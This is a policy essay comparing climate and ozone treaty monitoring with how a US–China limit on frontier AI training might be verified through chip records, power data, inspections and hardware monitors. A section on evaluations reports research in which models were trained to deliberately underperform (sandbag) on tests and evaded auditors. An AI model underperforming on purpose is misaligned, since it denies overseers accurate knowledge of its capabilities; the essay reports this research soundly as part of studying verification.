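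Most late reports have mundane explanations. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many developing countries describe tiny teams that lose trained staff, slow grants, and consultants who do much of the technical work.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing pledges and reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). About 59 were still pending in August 2026. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), from a US climate think tank, credits the committee with helping 106 countries to file their pledges, though many would probably have filed anyway. Twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's letters. In July 2026 the members disagreed, as they had in March, about whether to name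 those twelve, and postponed the decision again. The UN's registry of pledges and reports is public, so anyone can already work out which countries have not filed.

The reports vary a good deal. Elliott (2026), in *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, found that Canada listed 448 climate policies and Brazil seven, while Argentina, Russia and Saudi Arabia listed none. No G20 country estimated the emissions saved by each of its policies. Turkey gave two different sets of emissions figures, and its expert review established which was right for 2022.

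The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published in October 2026, calls the first round of reporting a solid start but says the public stage drew far less attention than its designers had hoped. The data in the first reports went only to 2022, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), and experts had reviewed 112 of the 140 reports by November 2026. Four-year-old figures are tolerable for emissions but would be useless for frontier AI because training compute grows so fast.

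### Why climate reporting gets by without inspectors

Burning a tonne of carbon always produces 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a researcher can estimate a country's fossil emissions using only the quantity of each fuel burned and its carbon content. Mines, refineries, ports and tax offices record fuel, and one country's exports appear in another's import figures. While India's report was missing, anyone could still estimate its emissions from the energy data.

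Those statistics can still be wrong. In 2015 China raised its coal consumption figures for earlier years by as much as 17 percent, or about 600 million tonnes for 2012. But a government could hardly hide half of its coal use, because too many buyers and sellers would have to go along with it.

Reports are less reliable for gases that nobody buys or sells, such as methane leaking from wells and pipelines. A team led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund used ground and aircraft measurements to estimate leaks from the US oil and gas industry, and in 2018 reported a total about 60 percent above the government's inventory. Satellites can now spot large methane plumes from single sites.

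Reporting and review can be useful even if neither the treaty nor its committee punishes anyone. A government that files a false report risks embarrassment, and a missing report leaves other governments only slightly less informed. The best evidence for how far outside measurement can go comes from the ozone treaty, under which countries reported almost no production of a banned chemical.

### The CFC-11 case

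Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol phased it out by 2010, and countries had reported production close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source. CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii were also rising and falling with those of other industrial gases that the wind carries from East Asia. The team considered whether changes in air circulation or the demolition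 of old buildings could explain the increase, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that runs undercover investigations, reported that eighteen foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the banned chemical, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

In May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues located much of the source. They used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record a spike whenever polluted air arrives from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards from each spike to estimate where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.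 The rise in eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants, although the quantities they reported finding were far too small to explain the measurements. Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 then reported the fall:

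| CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | Before the rise (2008–2012) | Change to 2019 from the higher level | In 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | similar to 2019 | down 18,000 since 2018 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 | down 10,000 since 2014–2017 | 5,000 |

Up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may remain in foam and stockpiles in eastern China, and would leak out over decades. But the researchers thought any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery had probably been avoided.

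Air measurements revealed the new CFC-11 emissions in China without foreign inspectors having to enter a factory, and the Montreal Protocol's members imposed no penalty on China. The measurements worked because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years, so a new source shows up against a predictable decline. The wind also carried the gas to Korea and Japan, where China could not stop others from measuring it. Even so, scientists took about six years to discover the rise in emissions and another year to find its main location.

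### What a secret training run would give away

A training run releases nothing that drifts across a border, but it needs chips and electricity, and their visibility depends on the size of the run. The table's figures are for a 100-day run on Nvidia H100 chips, assuming each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and the rest of the building.

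| Training run | Chips needed | Power drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 120 | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 120,000 | 160 megawatts |

The largest run would use as much electricity as about 130,000 American homes. The smallest would use less than a large supermarket.

Chip sales are the closest thing AI has to fuel statistics. A handful of companies design the best chips, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, and three companies supply nearly all the special memory they need. Records from these companies could show roughly how much compute each country has bought, but not what buyers do with it, and they miss smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024,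 with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips matched the H100, they could carry out twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. Foreign sales records also give little information about the chips that China makes for itself.

Power use is harder to hide at a large site. Analysts can count cooling units in satellite photographs, read building permits and estimate how many chips a data centre holds. Epoch AI has done this for some of the largest American sites. But none of this shows what the chips are computing, and a state can place a smaller cluster inside a factory or a military base. Each generation of chips also does more work per watt, so the same training run becomes harder to detect.

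*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties that would start regulating training at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 could perform 10²¹ operations in twelve days. Observing power use from outside is nearly useless at 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training.

A developer's declaration of a training run would be its own account, which inspectors would need to check. Members would first have to agree on what to count, since researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should include further training after a model's main run, or the compute used when people run the model. Once they had a definition, they could check a declaration quite well. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that at random moments, chips store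 fingerprints of the model they are training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask for the full training record, and repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it produced the same model.

Random sampling lets inspectors check a large site by examining relatively few chips. If 1 percent of the chips at a declared site are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a run on hidden chips entirely.

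Model evaluations measure what the parties actually fear. They are also the signal a government could fake most easily.

### Why a low score proves little

Coal buyers and sellers both want an accurate weight, but rival states have no similar shared interest in accurate tests of each other's AI. A state could conceal a breakthrough by reporting weak results or by not disclosing the model.

Even honest tests are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording a question can noticeably change the score. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is easier than helping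 a novice make a weapon.

That reasoning assumes the developer tried to get a good score, but under a treaty, developers would want a low one. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team that included the UK institute trained several models, some of which secretly held back on tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Testers who only asked questions failed to detect a model that imitated a weaker one, and examining its internal workings proved unreliable too.

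One method, a small amount of further training, did recover the hidden ability. A single correct example of the task was enough to bring the sandbagging models back to full performance. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that anyone had cheated. This matters less for a treaty than for a trial, because inspectors would mainly want to know what the model can do, and they could find out if the developer let them retrain it.

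### What inspectors would need to see

The verification plan proposed by Scher and colleagues starts with locating the chips. Intelligence agencies and police in each member state would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, satellite images, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. Members could also demand short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The plan covers chips already sold as well as new ones. New chips will soon outnumber the old, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They rule out voluntary declarations because each side would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

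Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, and would first need to distinguish those training a new model from those running an existing one. Developers could disguise one as the other, so researchers have been working on ways to check. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a verifier can rerun a sample of a model's answers to confirm that the declared model produced them. Chips whose output matched would have had less capacity left for secret training.

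Scher and colleagues want chips to eventually have built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring, which would mean fewer inspector visits and more freedom for legitimate users. They do not think it can replace inspectors yet, partly because an owner who hides a chip can also decline to update its software.

Checking the research ban would also mean interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Checking a limit on capability would require even more, because the test that worked in the sandbagging experiment would require inspectors to have the model itself and permission to retrain it. Warnings shared under the Paris Declaration or through the US-China incident channel could add to this evidence, though only after something had gone wrong.

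### Secrecy against access

The items on that list are among the most valuable secrets a company or a state owns. A training record contains the methods that give a laboratory its lead, and a thief who copies the finished model avoids the whole cost of making it. Military users would also reveal what they use AI for. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information through inspections as a drawback of their plan.

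Concerns about secrecy have helped block arms control inspections before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after six years of negotiation, arguing in part that it would expose defence work and trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, permits challenge inspections and lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and papers, but as of 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States and China may not be much more willing to request such inspections of each other under an AI agreement.

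Hardware could reduce the conflict by checking compliance with a rule without revealing anything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small second processor. This processor would monitor the chip's work and report whether it complied with an agreed rule, while the model and data stayed inside. The processor's design would be public so that both sides could look for hidden functions.

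Both sides would also have to trust the factory that built the monitoring device, and recent events do not encourage that trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. The following month Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. A Chinese inspector would have reason to suspect an American monitoring device, and an American inspector would have just as much reason to suspect a Chinese one. Building the devices jointly, or letting each side take apart a random selection of them, might help, but neither has been tried at anything like the necessary scale.

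How much access inspectors need depends partly on the compute limit. A cap of 10²⁷ operations could be checked largely through data on chip sales and power use, with inspectors visiting only the largest sites. A cap of 10²⁴ would require inspections nearly everywhere that has a few dozen good chips. Governments reluctant to admit foreign inspectors will therefore favour a high cap, which is easier to police but allows more dangerous models.

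### How good the checks must be

In the two-state race, a government that feared falling behind would hold back only if it thought the chance that its rival would also hold back was above five sixths. This gives a rough idea of how much confidence verification has to provide.

Suppose A begins by thinking its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. A's monitoring catches a fraction d of cheats and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that B is complying becomes

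0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)).

With d at 0.8, this is five sixths, so the monitoring has to catch more than 80 percent of cheats. Three independent methods that each catch half would be enough, since together they would miss only one cheat in eight. If A initially expects B to cheat four times out of five, the monitoring must catch more than 95 percent, which would take five such methods.

No single AI signal needs to be as good as the CFC-11 stations if there are several signals and they fail for different reasons. The second condition is hard to meet, because a cluster inside a military base could be hidden from satellites, sales records and whistleblowers at the same time. Monitoring also raises false alarms, which a government could use as an excuse to race.

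India's sixteen-month silence did no visible harm to the climate regime, but a similar silence from either AI power could restart the race between them.

Inspection is simpler to organise with only two main members, because each can demand the same access it grants. But there is no neutral majority to settle disputes over evidence. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about a power reading, they would need a third party they both trusted. By contrast, in the CFC-11 case, scientists from several countries could compare their measurements in public.

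The lower the cap, the harder it is to detect violations from outside. Detection would also have to be far faster than anything in the climate system. The CFC-11 monitoring stations took six years to establish that something was wrong, while a forbidden training run might last 100 days. Continuous monitoring inside known data centres could detect such a run within days, but a run at a hidden site might finish before an intelligence agency noticed the building.

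China's foam makers could stop using CFC-11, and the atmosphere then slowly resumed its recovery. But nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a forbidden AI model, so most checking under an AI agreement needs to take place before and during training. Under the Paris framework, nearly all checking takes place years after the emissions.

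## Different duties for rich and poor countries

Inspectors looking for hidden chips would need help from governments that have never had a frontier AI company, and those governments would want something in return. Climate negotiators met a similar demand in 1992 with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all countries share a duty but some must do more than others.

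### The lists of 1992

Article 3 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* calls on Parties to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and asks developed countries to take the lead. Under this principle, a country is expected to do more either because it contributed more to the problem or because it is more able to act. The preamble supports the first reason by noting that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions.

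In 1992 both reasons applied to the same countries, so negotiators listed them. Annex I of the convention lists the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, along with Russia and other industrialised countries of the former Soviet bloc. Annex II lists only the OECD members, which must also provide money. All other countries count as developing. According to a US Senate document on govinfo, there were 129 such countries, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea.

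The convention sets no income or emissions level at which a country moves from one group to the other, and the Parties can move a country into Annex I only if it agrees. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but both still count as developing countries under the convention. So do Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer per head than much of Europe.

Emissions have changed far more than the lists. These are approximate figures for fossil carbon dioxide, based on Global Carbon Project data:

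| | Share of world emissions, 1992 | Share, 2024 | Tonnes per person, 1992 | Tonnes per person, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 13% | 20 | 14 |
| European Union | 16% | 7% | 9 | 6 |
| China | 12% | 32% | 2 | 9 |
| India | 3% | 8% | 1 | 2 |

China now emits more than the other three together. There is still a case for treating it leniently, because the United States has produced about a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1850 and China only about 15 percent. But a list that groups China with Chad is no longer much of a guide to either responsibility or capability.

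### From Kyoto's exemption to "national circumstances"

In 1995 the Parties agreed in Berlin that their next treaty would set targets for Annex I countries and add no new commitments for the rest. The U.S. Senate responded in 1997 with a resolution from Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel that demanded "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries for the same period as the rich countries' targets. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

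The second condition makes it hard to say how much the exemption mattered. The Senate might well have rejected a Kyoto Protocol that bound China too, because it would still have raised American energy prices. But the exemption gave opponents a simple argument that they kept using. Before the 2009 climate conference, the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any successor to Kyoto that violated the resolution deserved the same fate.

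Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a compromise in November 2014. Their joint announcement kept the old formula and added the words "in light of different national circumstances", which Article 2 of the Paris Agreement repeats almost exactly. Circumstances can change, so the wording lets a country's duties grow as it gets richer.

The Paris Agreement also dropped the annexes and varied the duties by subject. Each Party sets its own target, developing countries that lack the capacity may report in less detail, and developed countries must still provide climate finance to developing ones. In September 2025 Xi Jinping promised that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035, its first absolute reduction target. China's huge clean-energy industry probably had more to do with that promise than the treaty's wording did, but Kyoto's lists had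 given China no reason to offer a target at all.

The same month, China told the World Trade Organization that it would stop seeking the special treatment that developing countries can claim in new trade negotiations, but that it was still a developing country.

### What happened to the money

At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They missed the target in 2020 and 2021. They reached $115.9 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the official count in the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The promise expired at the end of 2025, and the figures for that year will not appear before 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

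The official total includes private investment and export credits, and mostly counts commitments rather than payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026), written for ONE Data, part of an anti-poverty campaign group, matched the commitments to payments. Donors will probably later pay about a third of the gap, since projects take years. The rest is mostly money missing from donors' own records, or commitments without a matching payment.

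Loans are another problem. They made up 65 percent of public climate finance in 2024, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026). Oxfam counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, and marks down projects whose link to climate it thinks donors have overstated. The possible totals for 2024 are therefore far apart:

| Way of counting | 2024 total |
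|---|---|
| Official total | $136.7 billion |
| Official total, public money only | $101.6 billion |
| Public money traced to a payment | $60.4 billion |
| Value to the recipients, after discounting loans | $33–45 billion |

The Parties never agreed on what counts as climate finance, so each of these totals is defensible. They also never settled who has to pay, since the Paris Agreement does not define "developed countries", as the OECD points out. Low-income countries have gained least. They received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7 percent of the official total and less than in 2022, according to the OECD.

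In 2024 governments set a new climate-finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from a wider range of sources, with developed countries taking the lead. But most donors' multi-year pledges of public money expired in 2025, and Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that only five countries had made new ones. The UK was the only major donor to do so. The new pledges total less than $12 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan may still announce theirs, but the United States is not expected to.

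Some countries that the 1992 lists excuse from paying provide climate finance anyway. In *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the “Usual Suspects”*, Higgins (2026) traced that sum to countries other than the convention's traditional contributors.

### The ozone treaty's grace period and fund

The Montreal Protocol also treated poor countries differently, but it used a formula and a deadline. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and reach zero in 2010.

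China and India refused to join on those terms alone, so in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching, such as the extra expense of refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different coolant. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

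Differentiation worked better here because the grace period had an end date and the fund would pay for developing countries to meet it. Industrialised countries could therefore accept a temporary disadvantage, and developing countries could accept the deadline. The fund also paid for particular factories to close or convert, which inspectors could confirm, whereas climate donors mostly judge their own contributions. In 1999, for instance, the fund agreed to pay China $150 million in stages to shut down its CFC production.

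When the members added a group of chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, they also sorted developing countries by their needs. China and most others had to freeze consumption in 2024, while India and a few very hot countries that depend on air conditioning have until 2028.

Payment did not guarantee compliance, since the illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s came largely from China. The fund's task was also easy compared with climate finance. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $320 million a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the annual sum rich countries promised for climate in 2009. The substitutes were cheap, and countries outside the protocol lost access to trade in the chemicals. Poor countries' switch to clean energy will cost trillions, so climate negotiators could not simply have copied the fund. They could, however, have adopted a deadline and a formula, which required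 no money.

### Sorting states by income, responsibility or capability

Sorting countries by income, historical responsibility or present capability produced roughly the same groups in the 1992 climate regime, but it produces different groups for AI.

Income is a poor basis for assigning duties under a frontier AI agreement. Norway and Switzerland are among the richest countries but have no frontier developer, while China is a middle-income country with the second-strongest AI industry. A rule based on income would put heavier duties on Norway and Switzerland than on China.

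Historical responsibility also works differently for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that rich countries emitted left less of a limited budget for others. Past training runs used up no such budget, so training GPT-4 in 2022 did not make it harder for Kenya to train a model now. A cap on training would change that, because states that had already trained large models would keep them while latecomers could not build their own. Early developers would then owe the others something for a privilege that the treaty created. That is a reason for them to pay for inspections and share the benefits, but not a reason to give latecomers a higher limit, which would defeat the cap's purpose.

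Capability is what other states fear, so it is the right basis for the limit itself. It changes quickly, however, so the parties to a treaty would have to keep measuring it.

### Where the computing power is

The best available measure of capability is compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of China's own chip production to work out where AI chips end up. An older snapshot, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, covers large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual kind of AI chip. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the power capacity of companies' announced data centres. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a fourth estimate, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

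| What the estimate covers | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Large GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Power of AI data centres expected by 2030 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| "Intelligent computing capacity", Chinese estimate | 31% | 39% | 30% |

The Chinese estimate differs so much from the others that it probably counts many kinds of chip they ignore. The other estimates may also be too low for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat published Chinese data as a lower bound because the country discloses so little, and announced plans are a particularly poor guide there. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

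All four estimates put well over half of the world's AI compute in two countries. Frontier training is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows the United States and China with nearly all of the estimated training compute in one large database of notable models. A limit on AI must therefore bind those two countries. It also needs the states that make the chips and chipmaking machines, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

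Beyond them, the answer depends on the height of the cap, because even a small share of the world's chips can support a large training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. A country with 1 percent of that has 171,000 of them, enough for a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Even a country with 0.01 percent could reach 1.5 × 10²⁵, fifteen times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Only a few countries could break a cap of 10²⁷, while almost any country with a serious university could break a cap of 10²⁴.

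### Why China can't be exempt

Kyoto could exempt China and still achieve a little, because every tonne Germany didn't emit reduced the total in the air whatever China did. In the two-state AI race, exempting China would mean that the United States restrained itself while its rival kept racing, which is the worst outcome for the restrained side. Chinese models are only months behind, so China would soon be building the systems that the treaty was meant to prevent. The US Senate objected to Kyoto's exemption because it put American factories at a disadvantage, and it would not accept an exemption that did the same to the American military.

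Chinese officials have not asked for an exemption in AI, but they do speak for developing countries on the subject. China sponsored a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. China could also fairly object to an equal cap. If neither country could train models above 10²⁵ operations, the United States would still have the better models it has already trained and about seven times as many chips to run them.

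Negotiators could answer this without giving China a looser cap. They might limit the total stock of chips as well as the size of training runs, or let China buy chips for inspected uses until it had caught up in ordinary computing. Unequal limits are risky. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers considered it an insult, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

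### The Global South's case

A country such as Ghana or Bolivia cannot train frontier models today, so by promising not to, it would give up only the possibility of doing so later. It would also be accepting that foreigners decide how good the AI in its hospitals and schools may become. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it.

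Developing countries have had little say in the rules so far. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Nearly all of those 118 were in the Global South.

Their governments also have more influence than their share of chips suggests. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter a good deal in preventing an AI catastrophe. Some could host the supercomputers or cloud data centres where developers train dangerous models, and India had already built eighteen supercomputers under a national programme. Others have programmers who could retrain a freely released model into a more dangerous one. Kenyan and Ugandan workers have labelled much of the data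 that companies use to make models behave. Abungu and colleagues suggest such countries could raise wages and taxes in that industry, which would make capable models more expensive to build.

That last proposal is unconvincing. Data labelling is a small part of the cost of a frontier model, AI systems now do much of the labelling, and the companies could move the rest elsewhere. The diplomatic argument is stronger. Developing countries slowed climate policy by arguing that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth, and won looser patent rules on medicines by putting public health first. If they came to see advanced AI as essential to their development, they could turn the UN against any limit on it.

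Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI offer at least one of three things:

- **Access to systems.** Developers would let poorer countries use strong models cheaply, through the internet, and keep the models on their own machines.
- **Resources.** The UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI that would supply computing power, data and training to countries without them.
- **Money.** The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asks AI companies to promise now that they will give away a share of any truly enormous future profits.

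Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, later combined some of these ideas in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The paper proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, stop it from spreading to irresponsible actors abroad, and share its benefits with other states that do the same.

Climate finance shows the risk of relying on voluntary pledges, which donors can let lapse in a bad year. An automatic charge would be safer. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects America's largest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A charge of 0.1 percent on that spending would raise about $670 million, roughly twice the Multilateral Fund's annual budget. This could pay for a great deal of subsidised access and for inspectors that poorer members could not afford, though it would not transform any economy.

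### Article IV as a model and a warning

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known example of such a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed states that could help them develop it to do so. Under Article VI, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

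In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Today nine do, and almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alliances and American pressure deserve much of the credit, but many governments could not have defended the treaty at home without the promise of civilian nuclear technology.

Article IV is hard to police because peaceful nuclear technology can bring a state most of the way to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran defended its uranium enrichment plants as an Article IV right for decades. The line between permitted and forbidden uses is even less clear in AI, where the same chips can serve a hospital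 and train a forbidden model on the same day.

The nuclear regime's partial remedy was to supply fuel instead of the means to make it. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee access to hosted models while restricting the transfer of large clusters or of the models themselves. The guarantee would matter as much as the access, because a government that runs its tax office on an American model needs to know that the model will still work after a quarrel with Washington. A reserve of computing power under international control could give it some assurance.

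Permanently unequal duties can also cause resentment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear power as a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can qualify. More than fifty years later, the five states that qualify still have their weapons, and India has always called the arrangement discriminatory. An AI treaty that named the United States and China as the permanent owners of frontier AI would invite the same charge. It would do better to state conditions under which the limits loosen for everyone at once.

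### If training moves to an exempt country

Developers could respond to a limit by moving training abroad, as some carbon-heavy industry moved production under Kyoto. Data centres are easier to build abroad than steelworks because their output travels by cable. Gulf states already offer developers cheap energy and capital. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. By the same calculation as before, that is enough power for about 3.6 million H100s, which could perform 3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. The UNFCCC still counts the Emirates as a developing country, so an AI treaty that copied the 1992 lists would exempt one of the largest planned training sites.

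The simplest approach is to relax every duty for poorer states except the limit on training runs. They could pay no fees, report less often and get help with inspections, but they would make the same promise as other states not to host a forbidden training run. Most of them would give up nothing by making it. This approach also avoids the mistake of the Kyoto Protocol, which excused developing countries from binding emissions limits and then had no way to bring them in.

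Another reply is that a relocated data centre usually has an owner whose home government could regulate it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States. In 26 countries, all the investment linked to a data-centre operator came from American companies, and in eight it all came from Chinese ones. Only five countries had both. The United States and China could therefore regulate much of the world's relocated training by binding their own companies wherever they build.

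Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where AI companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the headquarters nor the work alone gives a government control, so an AI treaty would need the cooperation of both the home state and the host state.

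Chips also leak through third countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. One countermeasure is to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University have studied the uses and limits of such methods for catching smugglers. The check could show that a cluster had left the country that declared it, but not what its chips were computing.

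None of this would stop a state that had its own skilled developers and a large stock of chips and wanted to defy the limit. Very few states outside the main two come close to having those resources now. A treaty could cover new ones by borrowing Montreal's formula, so that any member whose compute passed a set amount would take on full duties, including permanent inspectors, without a vote and without having to volunteer.

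### Differentiation under the five tests

Because one exempt state that hosted a dangerous run could harm everyone, the exemptions must stop short of the limit itself.

Different duties for rich and poor countries help most when a treaty needs many members. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) helped persuade almost every state to join the UNFCCC. An AI limit could begin with far fewer countries, so concessions to the rest are less urgent. They become more valuable as training gets cheaper and more countries become able to exceed the limit.

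A treaty that assigns duties by capability also gives governments a reason to understate their capability. At present they have an incentive to overstate it, and a Chinese institute says China has more computing power than the United States. If a high total brought inspectors and fees, the official figure might fall. Members would have to rely on chip sales and power data instead of national statistics, just as the Montreal Protocol's formula relied on chemicals that were made and sold.

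Ten years would be far too long for a grace period. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the compute that triggers full duties would reach the threshold in just under four years, and a country with a tenth would reach it in about two. Any grace period for reporting or fees should therefore end when a country reaches a set amount of compute, not on a fixed date.

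Models trained during a grace period would outlast it, and some benefits shared under a treaty would be just as hard to reverse. Members can cut off a country's access to a hosted model within minutes if the country misuses it, but they can't take back a copy of the model, and recovering chips would take something close to seizure.

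## Decisions by consensus at the annual conference

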